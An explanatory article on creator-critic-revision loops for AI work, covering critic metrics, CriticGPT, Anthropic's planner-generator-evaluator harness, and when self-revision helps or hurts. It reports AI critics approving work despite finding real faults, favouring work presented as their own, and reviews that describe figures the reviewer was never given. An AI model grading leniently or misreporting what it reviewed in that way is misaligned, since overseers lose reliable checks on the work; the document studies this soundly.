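# Creator-critic-revision workflows for AI-generated work

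## What a creator-critic-revision workflow is

In a creator-critic-revision workflow, one AI agent writes a draft, a second agent looks for faults in it, and the draft goes back for revision until it passes or reaches the limit on rounds. An agent here is a language model with instructions and, often, tools such as web search or a code runner. Amazon Web Services' *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops* lists content generation, code review and policy enforcement among the uses.

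The deliverable is the finished work that somebody will use, such as a report, a program or a presentation. The creator writes the draft and usually revises it too. The critic examines the draft and reports faults. Each reported fault is called a finding, whether or not it is real. A round is one pass of criticism followed by one revision. Other writers call the creator a generator, writer or actor, and the critic an evaluator, grader, reviewer or verifier.

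### The loop

```
draft = creator(request)
for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    findings = critic(request, draft)
    if findings is empty:
        return draft              # the draft passes
    draft = creator(request, draft, findings)
return draft                      # rounds ran out
```

The run ends when the critic finds no more problems in the draft or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If it ends at the maximum, no critic has reviewed the creator's latest changes. Many versions are less strict and accept a draft that has only minor problems or whose score passes a threshold.

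Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), sample code from the developer of the Claude models, implements the loop almost literally. One function generates, another evaluates, and a third calls them in turn. The evaluator receives its criteria, the task and the current draft, and returns a verdict with a comment. The generator receives the task, every earlier attempt and the latest comment. In the sample run, the task is to write a stack, a simple data structure, whose three operations must each take constant time. The evaluator correctly finds that the first draft does this, but it withholds a pass and recommends adding error handling, type hints and documentation, which the second draft supplies. The evaluator's instructions allow a pass only when it has no further suggestions, and the code has no cap on rounds, so the loop would run indefinitely if the evaluator always suggested another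 improvement.

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, uses "workflow" more narrowly to mean a system in which program code fixes the sequence of steps, rather than one in which the model directs its own process. The loop above is a workflow in this sense because code sets the order of turns, though the creator or the critic may be free to search, run programs and open files within a turn.

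### A market brief with four faults

Suppose a maker of electric cargo bikes is thinking of selling in a neighbouring country and asks a model for a two-page market brief. The brief must cover the size of the market, the sales outlook, the registration rules, and a comparison of three competitors' prices. The draft reads well but has four faults.

1. An arithmetic slip. The brief multiplies 40,000 bikes a year by an average price of €3,000 and gets €12 million. The product is €120 million.
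2. A citation that does not support its claim. The brief cites a trade association's report for a forecast that sales will double in five years, and the report contains only past sales.
3. An omitted requirement. The price comparison is missing.
4. A false belief from training. The brief states that bikes of this class need no registration. They do, but the training text so often had it the other way that the model produces the wrong rule whenever the subject comes up.

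A critic needs something different to catch each of these problems. It can find the multiplication slip from the draft alone, since both factors and the product are on the page. It has to open the cited report to find the problem with the citation. It needs the original request to notice the missing comparison, because a brief with no price table would be fine for a client who didn't want one. Checking the registration claim requires either a source outside the model or a critic that learned the rule correctly.

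### Counting what a critic finds

Suppose a critic returns five findings on this brief. Two identify real problems, the wrong total and the missing comparison. The other three are wrong, because the growth rate, currency conversion and company name they object to are all correct. Three measures describe the critic's performance.

- Recall is the share of real faults that the critic found: 2 of 4, or 50%.
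- Precision is the share of findings that are real: 2 of 5, or 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 44%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a critic can't get a high score by doing well on only one of them. If a critic objects to every sentence in a forty-sentence brief, four of which have faults, its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%. Its F1 is 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%. Low recall leaves faults in the deliverable, and low precision makes the creator change things that were already right.

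Nobody can compute recall on real work, because nobody knows how many faults a draft contains. Researchers get around this by inserting faults on purpose, called planted errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five in each of 30 pieces of work (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error, for a precision of 31.5% and a recall of 27.1%. The critic of the market brief did well by comparison. However, the method somewhat understates precision, because it counts a finding as false even when it describes a genuine fault that nobody planted.

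### What the critic sees, and which model it is

A language model answers using its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge stored in them parametric memory. The context is everything the model can read when it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, files and tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Each turn of a conversation adds to the context, and the model rereads all of it before writing the next reply. The largest context windows now hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), though accuracy declines as they fill.

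A session is one such running conversation with its own context. A new session with the same model uses the same weights but starts without the earlier conversation. Because the weights are the same, the false belief about registration appears in a second session even though nobody entered it there. Many products also save notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of the next, so a critic in a new session may begin with something the creator wrote down.

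A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of training. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) groups the ten models it tests into three families: Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini and Gemma models, and OpenAI's GPT and GPT-OSS models. A critic can therefore be the same model as the creator, a different model from the same family, or a model from another family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures these three cases separately.

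Anyone who sets up a critic must choose whether it sees the conversation that produced the draft, and whether it is the same model that wrote the draft or a different one. These choices are independent, which gives four combinations, though people often treat them as one choice.

| | The critic sees the producing conversation | The critic has a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| **The creator's model** | Same-conversation review: the user asks the session that wrote the brief to check it | Fresh-context review by the same model: a new session receives the request and the brief |
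| **Another model** | Cross-model review with the transcript: a different model receives the brief and the whole conversation behind it | Cross-model review in a fresh context: a different model receives the request and the brief |

The two choices address different problems. According to slides on code review from UT Austin, a builder's own diagnosis anchors its second look, which can be remedied by starting again from the finished work. A blind spot common to a model family recurs on every re-check, so the remedy is a different model. In the market brief, a creator that calculated the €12 million earlier in the conversation still has its working in context when it checks the total. A new session of the same model doesn't have that working, but it is no better placed to check the registration rule.

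Asking another model to review work usually changes both the model and the context. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested ten review conditions. Six used a different model from the creator's, and all six gave that model a fresh context instead of the conversation that produced the work. As Song acknowledges, the experiment therefore cannot show how the choice of model and the choice of context interact. Khullar and colleagues come closer to testing a different model with the producing conversation. In some of their tests, they place another model's work in the judge's own earlier turn, so that the conversation presents it as the judge's work.

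Each cell also covers more than one setup. Within same-conversation review, Khullar and colleagues distinguish a model that rates its work in the same reply from one that is asked to rate it a turn later. Fresh-context critics differ in what they are shown. In the earlier preprint, Song tested one fresh-session critic that saw both the original request and the work, and another that saw only the work. Only a critic that saw the request could have noticed that the price comparison was missing.

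Fresh-context review is an optional part of the workflow, and it can also be done without the loop. Song's protocol reviews the finished work once, in a new session, and returns the findings. Another round is optional. The guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes review both with and without a loop. A reviewing subagent (a helper that runs in its own context) sees only the code changes and the review criteria, and returns its findings to the main session, which can stop there or fix the gaps and ask for another review. A loop can also run entirely inside one conversation, without a fresh context. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether a fresh context catches more problems.

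### Origins

People separated writing from checking long before there were language models. Song points to programmers who check a colleague's code, scientists who referee experiments from other laboratories, and editors who work on other people's manuscripts, and proposes applying the same principle with a different session instead of a different person. An outside editor wasn't present for the drafting and hasn't learned everything the author learned, so the editor belongs in the lower-right cell of the table. A new session of the same model belongs in the upper-right cell, because it lacks the drafting context but has the same training as the session that wrote the draft.

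The loop entered the research literature in several forms around 2022 and 2023. One was Constitutional AI, which used a model's critiques and revisions of its own answers as training data. The form closest to the workflow described here came from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model plays every part, with no extra training, under three prompts. With *x* for the request, *y*ₜ for the draft at step *t* and *fb*ₜ for the feedback on it, the method runs as follows:

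- first draft: *y*₀ = model(drafting prompt, *x*)
- feedback: *fb*ₜ = model(feedback prompt, *x*, *y*ₜ)
- revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = model(revision prompt, *x*, *y*₀, *fb*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *fb*ₜ)

The loop stops after a set number of steps, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. The reviser gets every earlier draft and comment so that it can avoid repeating mistakes, while the critic gets only its prompt, the request and the current draft. In the equations, the critic uses the creator's model but works in a fresh context, so Song's description of Self-Refine as staying within a single session and inheriting that session's biases does not fit the critic.

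On seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies were preferred 74.6% of the time, against 25.4% for its plain drafts. In mathematics, GPT-4 only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak point there was the critic, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases, in mathematics and in making code faster, where refinement had failed, and traced most of the failures to the feedback. It proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of the cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The reviser mishandled good advice in only 6%. These models are several generations old, and the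 percentages are out of date.

The pattern's common industry name, "evaluator-optimizer", comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). The guide recommends the workflow when there are clear criteria and repeated refinement measurably improves the work. The two signs of a good fit are that a person's feedback demonstrably improves the model's output and that a model can give that kind of feedback itself. The market brief meets the first condition on every fault, because the creator will correct the page if told that the total is out by a factor of ten or that bikes of this class need registration. It meets the second for the arithmetic, and for the missing comparison if the critic has the request. But a critic with the same training as the creator and no outside source probably won't catch the registration error.

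Newer systems keep the two roles and give the critic more ways to check the work. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a set-up in which a planner expands a one-sentence idea into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator checks it, as code review and quality assurance do in a human software team. The evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would. In the first version, each criterion had a hard threshold, and a stage of the build that fell below any of them went back to the generator with a detailed explanation of what had gone wrong.

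## How the critic examines a draft

A critic needs the request, the draft and sources to check the draft against, but critics don't reliably report when any of these are missing. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models review machine-learning conference submissions and left out the figures in half of the test conditions. The review form had a field for comments on figures, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if there were none. Half of the reviews written without figures described them anyway. Asking the critic to report missing material is therefore a weak safeguard. It is safer to have the program that runs the loop confirm that every file reached the critic.

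### From "is this good?" to questions with answers

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which the critic judges the draft. "Is this a good market brief?" invites a general impression. A more useful rubric would ask:

- Does every total follow from the figures beside it?
- Does each cited source contain the claim that cites it?
- Does the brief cover everything in the request, including three competitors' prices?
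- Does an official source confirm each legal rule?

The critic can answer each of these questions with yes or no and explain why. The question about coverage comes from the request, and the others would apply to almost any business report.

Taste is harder to break down in this way. Prithvi Rajasekaran, the engineer behind Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator, started with web pages, where Claude's unprompted designs worked but looked bland. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), he argues that a model can't consistently answer whether a design is beautiful, but can judge whether it follows stated principles. (A harness is the code and instructions that run a model on a task.) He gave the critic four criteria:

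- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own identity.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and stock components. Purple gradients over white cards, a familiar sign of AI-made pages, fail.
- Craft: spacing, contrast, colour harmony and typographic hierarchy.
- Functionality: whether users can work out what the page does and complete a task without guessing.

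Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. He also showed the critic example designs with detailed score breakdowns, to align its scores with his preferences and reduce drift between rounds. Calibrating a critic this way makes it approximate one person's judgement, which is fine if that person is the client.

The creator received the same four criteria, and its first drafts were noticeably better than Claude's unprompted pages even before the critic had commented. So the rubric alone accounts for some of the improvement. Its wording also had a side effect, because the pages converged on a similar look after Rajasekaran wrote that the best designs are "museum quality". He ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page, and a full run could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though he regularly preferred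 a middle version to the last one. In one run, for a Dutch art museum, the creator had a polished dark landing page by the ninth round, then discarded it and rebuilt the site as a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms.

### Opening the file

A model can write a presentation as code without ever seeing a slide, and then it has no way of knowing that a heading runs off the edge. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested a remedy. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's deliverable with a human professional's. Many of GPT-5's failures came from obvious formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a prompt with compulsory checks. Before submitting, the model had to:

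1. convert every page or slide into an image;
2. look at each image for text or graphics that were cut off, overlapping, blank or hard to read;
3. write small programs to detect blank pages, overlaps and breaches of a page limit;
4. summarise the request's instructions and match them to the parts of the deliverable that met them;
5. open each file and confirm that it had exactly the files it meant to submit.

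If the model found a formatting fault, it had to fix the fault and go through the list again. One agent acted as both creator and critic, so the test evaluates the method of checking and not the value of a separate critic.

After the change, GPT-5 visually inspected its deliverables 97% of the time, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, vanished. The rate of egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate with the human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

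Patwardhan and colleagues rightly credit inspection with only part of the improvement. The same prompt also specified which software to use for PDFs, recommended particular fonts, and banned a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers. Those instructions alone may well have removed the black squares. The PowerPoint result is less encouraging. The model inspected nearly all of its work, but almost two-thirds of the presentations still had egregious errors, either because it didn't recognise them in the images or because it couldn't fix them.

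Each tool can find only some faults. Rendering the market brief would show if the price table ran off the page, but not any of the brief's four faults. Finding those requires other tools, such as a code runner to check the arithmetic and a web search to check the registration rule.

### What a usable finding contains

OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to attach each criticism to a quoted passage. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user requests a function that opens files only if they are inside one directory. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's path. CriticGPT flags this check because a directory with a similar name would pass it, as would a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location), and it suggests a safer function. The creator therefore receives the fault's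 location, an explanation and a suggested fix. A revision loop also needs a measure of how serious the fault is.

For the wrong total in the market brief, a complete finding might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | "Market size", the sentence with the annual total |
| Evidence | 40,000 × €3,000 = €120 million; the draft has €12 million |
| Severity | Critical, because the client would reject a market ten times larger than the brief suggests |
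| Proposed fix | Correct the total and recalculate every figure that depends on it |

"Check the figures in the market section" would be correct but nearly useless, because the creator would have to find the fault again. The evidence matters most because it lets the creator test the finding before acting on it, in this case with one multiplication. A severity rating lets the workflow accept a draft with a few minor faults. The proposed fix deserves the least trust, since bad advice caused most of the failed revisions in the Self-Refine experiments. The creator should be able to agree that a fault exists but reject the fix, which is easier if the critic states them separately.

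When a draft omits something, such as the price comparison, the critic has no passage to quote, so it has to quote the request and report that nothing in the draft answers it. Complex software bugs can also span many lines, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate how well their format handles those.

### A critic that operates the application

Rajasekaran then applied his design method to complete applications, initially with Claude Opus 4.5. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into a specification with 16 features, to be built in ten stages he called sprints. Before each sprint, the creator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The critic reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. This "sprint contract" was in effect a rubric for that sprint's work. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria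 for the level editor.

The critic then used the application through Playwright, a tool that operates a web browser from code. It tried the controls, tested the interfaces that let other programs call the application, and examined the database. It checked the sprint against the contract and also scored it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a hard threshold.

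*Harness design for long-running application development* gives three of the critic's findings, all specific enough for the creator to act on directly. One criterion required a tool that fills a rectangle with tiles when the user drags across it. The critic reported that tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended, and that the code for filling the area existed but didn't run properly when the user released the mouse. Another finding gave the file and line of a faulty Delete key handler, explained why its condition was never met, and provided the correct condition.

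For comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent, which took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its game looked reasonable, but the characters didn't respond to any input. The full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, though a character overlapped with a platform after jumping on it, and a high wall blocked one level.

In early runs, the critic found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and neglected edge cases, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

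A hard threshold offers little protection against a critic that excuses the faults it finds, because the same critic assigns the score. A separate critic can still be lenient, and self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to favour work that the conversation presents as its own, can't fully explain this leniency. Anthropic attributes it to language models' tendency to be generous towards any language model's work, but says that developers can make a separate critic sceptical far more easily than they can make a creator critical of its own work.

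Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while the experiment was under way. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the critic review the whole application after each build. He tested this version by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First review | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
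| Second review | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third review | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

The three reviews together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rebuilds done in response to criticism cost $42.77, about four times as much. The first review found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The critic couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

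The newer model also changed when the critic was worth using. The build was near the limit of Opus 4.5's ability, and the critic caught meaningful problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably alone, so the critic only added cost on those parts, though it still helped with the parts that remained difficult. Rajasekaran concludes that a critic is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably. Developers therefore have to reconsider whether to use one with each new model.

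All of this is one engineer's account of a few runs, without a controlled trial. Besides a critic, the $200 game maker had a planner, sprint contracts, design guidance and eighteen times as much running time as the $9 version, so the comparison can't isolate the critic's contribution. Rajasekaran also tuned the critic to agree with him and then judged the results himself. The logs are better evidence than the comparison because they record specific faults that the critic found in work the creator had handed over as finished.

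### Finding more faults, or inventing them

Telling a lenient critic to look harder can uncover more real problems, but it can also produce more false findings. In the example from the market brief, the critic returned five findings, two of them real. Suppose that stricter instructions produce ten findings, three of them real. Recall rises from 50% to 75%, precision falls from 40% to 30%, and F1 barely changes, from 44% to 43%. The creator now has to resist seven false findings instead of three.

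OpenAI's researchers were working on this problem before the current loops existed, though their critics advised people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise a passage with respect to a given topic and to criticise such summaries. When asked for a criticism, the model had to supply one even if the summary was perfect. They therefore trained it to answer two further questions: does this summary have a flaw, and is this criticism valid and helpful? For each question they calculated a score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers:

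score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A developer can use the first score to decide whether to request criticism at all, and the second to discard weak criticism afterwards.

In the main experiment, people looked for faults in summaries, alone or with eight suggestions from the model. Those with suggestions reported about 50% more faults. The extra reports could have been false, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers with suggestions found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

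Recall rose substantially with almost no loss of precision, but a person decided which suggestions to keep. An automatic loop passes all suggestions to the creator unless something else filters them.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, which suggests that even the larger models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their criticism. If a loop stops when the critic reports no flaws, this is a reason to ask separately how likely the draft is to contain one.

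Two years later, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors then rated criticisms of the code on whether they caught the planted bug and whether they included invented bugs or nitpicks. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. But the models also invented bugs and nitpicked far more often. Criticisms with more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

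The researchers made this trade adjustable. Their search procedure generated 28 candidate criticisms of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λn*

where *r* is a trained model's estimate of how highly people would rate the criticism, *n* is the number of passages it objects to, and *λ* is a number chosen in advance. Suppose one candidate has *r* = 2.0 and two objections, and another has *r* = 1.4 and five. With *λ* = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short candidate wins. With *λ* = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes this as controlling how aggressively the critic looks for problems.

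McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for training, since finding out would have required separate data collection and training for each one. In a creator-critic loop, the best setting depends largely on how the creator handles false findings. A cautious critic is better if the creator follows every instruction, because each invented fault may then damage a correct passage. If the creator can check the evidence and reject findings, a more aggressive critic mainly adds time. In the OpenAI study, human contractors did this filtering. Working with CriticGPT, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

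CriticGPT was also useful on answers that nobody had tampered with. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a criticism, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. However, the main tests used short extracts of code, so the results provide little evidence about how well CriticGPT finds faults that depend on comparing distant parts of a long document.

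### Whether models scrutinise long documents

Alharbi's audit tested this on 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two models with openly available weights that can read images as well as text. The submission deadline fell after both models' training data ended, so neither could have learned the papers or their reviews in training. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and checked that a reviewer could detect each one. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it disagreed with the results, some reversed a conclusion or a trend, and some misdescribed a figure. An error counted as found only if the review correctly identified both its location and its nature.

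The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They found 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the figures. The table shows the share found by each model.

| Model and material | Ordinary prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
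| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Telling a critic what to compare takes little effort and roughly doubled the number of errors it found, but it still missed 78% of the errors. Giving the models the figures led them to find fewer errors overall and give higher scores, and neither model reliably checked any visual error against its figure. As with the GDPval presentations, giving a model an image didn't ensure that it inspected the image usefully.

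Performance also varied greatly by type of error. Under the ordinary prompt and without figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the contradictory numbers. Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%, respectively, and neither model found any of the reversed trends.

The scores were no better as a guide to quality. Human reviewers had given clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A loop that passed any draft scoring at least 6 would have passed the typical rejected paper. Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL act as editor and decide whether to accept each paper after reading it and its pair of reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, no more often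 than accepting every paper with an average score of 6 or above.

These rates come from two models well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Another weakness is that Pixtral-Large proposed the planted errors, served as one of the two reviewers, and judged which errors the reviews had found. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them, which is some reassurance about the judging but not about the choice of errors. The human comparison covers only the scores. Nobody asked human reviewers to look for the planted errors, so the audit can't show whether they would have caught more.

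## How the draft is revised, and when revision makes it worse

The reviser, usually the creator itself, works from the request, the draft and the critic's findings. Some workflows, such as Self-Refine, also include every earlier draft and comment. Others skip the findings and just ask the model to improve its answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

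The critic of the market brief returned five findings, two of them correct. A good reviser would correct the total, add the price comparison and reject the other three findings. A worse one might accept a false finding and replace a correct growth rate with a wrong one, or reject a true finding and leave out the price comparison. It can also apply a true finding badly, for example by changing the total from €12 million to €120 million but leaving a later revenue estimate that is based on the old figure and is now inconsistent with the new one.

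Some workflows explicitly let the reviser keep the original answer, but a reviser can overuse this option. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had the model OLMo-3-7B reconsider its answers to 1,319 school maths problems, only 533 of which were correct, and reply KEEP or CHANGE. The model replied KEEP 869 times, and the program also treated 432 unclear replies as KEEP. After revision, the number of correct answers was still 533.

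A reviser can also choose how much to change. A targeted edit replaces the sentence with the wrong total and whatever depends on it. A full rewrite regenerates the whole brief, so figures that were correct may come out wrong. Some findings need a rewrite, for example if the client wanted the brief organised by competitor. An edit is enough for most, but a model asked for "an improved version" may rewrite the whole brief anyway. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, using Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When they let Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsider its clues, it replaced about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

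### The fix-and-break model

Suppose that a draft consists of items that are each right or wrong, such as the statements in a brief or the answers in a test. Let *a* be the share that is right, *f* the share of wrong items that a round fixes, and *b* the share of right items that it breaks. After one round, the share that is right is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term is the right items that survived and the second is the wrong items that the reviser fixed. Subtracting *a* gives the change:

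(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

This is positive only while

*a* < *f* / (*f* + *b*)

With *f* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, the limit is about 86%. A draft that is 70% right rises to 75.5%, and one that is 90% right falls to 88.5%. The reviser is equally skilled in both cases, but the better draft has more right statements to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. In a brief with 40 statements, 36 of them right, a round of revision would on average fix 1.2 statements and break 1.8. To avoid making this brief worse on average, the reviser would have to break no more than one in 30 of the right statements.

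If both rates stay the same in every round, the limit is also where accuracy settles. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this for any number of rounds. In the notation used here, with *L* = *f* / (*f* + *b*) and *a*₀ for the first draft, the share that is right after *t* rounds is

*L* − (1 − *f* − *b*)ᵗ(*L* − *a*₀)

The 90% draft would fall to 88.5%, then 87.5%, then 86.9%, and continue towards 86%. The 70% draft would rise towards the same level.

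The model assumes constant rates, which is probably generous for *f*, because a reviser is likely to fix the easy faults first and leave harder ones for later rounds. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state model and calls it a deliberately coarse simplification, though it reports that the rates were stable enough for accurate predictions. The rates also differ between models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round while GPT-3.5's kept rising to 68% by the third. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly, which a second look doesn't easily fix. If that is right, a better creator starts with a higher *a* and may also have a lower *f*, both of which make another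 round less worthwhile.

Zhang measured both rates for models that reconsidered their answers without any outside evidence. The break-even column below follows from the counts.

| Model and task | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
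| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no reading questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | 92.2% |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one broke nearly a fifth of its right answers and still more than doubled its score, because it had few to break. The larger one broke only about one in twenty and ended up worse off. (A score of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on this test, so part of its gain may come from answers that were incomplete or badly formatted the first time.)

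The formula's agreement with the table is not evidence for it, because within a single round the formula is true by arithmetic. It becomes a prediction when someone applies rates from one batch of drafts to the next, and its accuracy then depends on the rates staying stable. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses an equivalent pair of rates and examines how well they carry over to new tasks and to different kinds of revision.

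### Revision without outside help

The best-known evidence that revision can make answers worse comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They had a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again with access to the review. In one version, a program with the right answers stopped the loop as soon as the model got a question right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

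| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the right answers as a stop signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The stop signal sets *b* to zero because the model never gets to change a right answer. Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction using this signal, which isn't available when the answers are unknown. Without it, the gains turned into losses. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was right. Accuracy on common-sense questions may have collapsed partly because the wrong options in that multiple-choice test also look relevant, so a request to review the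 answer could push the model to pick another one.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the Self-Refine result on a task where the model had to write a text that included a given set of concepts. With Madaan and colleagues' prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%. The earlier gain came from revision making up for an unclear prompt. As in Anthropic's web-page experiment, clearer criteria alone improved the first draft.

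A year later, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research and traced the problem to the feedback. Models could usually revise well when given reliable criticism, such as from a code runner or search engine, but no major study had shown that they could produce such criticism of their own work on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Training on large amounts of feedback also helped.

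Newer results mostly support the survey and narrow the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper. Stav and colleagues tested five models from several developers, again without tools or outside feedback. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the problems from right to wrong. On difficult reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model corrected only 12.75% of the same set, so its accuracy slipped from 35% to 34.5%.

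Zhang's results also vary by task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On a yes/no question, changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Zhang tried five revision instructions on the yes/no questions with 11 models. All five reduced average accuracy, and a neutral request reduced it least. Stronger encouragement to switch broke more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. An instruction such as "find what is wrong with this" may therefore raise *b* more than *f*.

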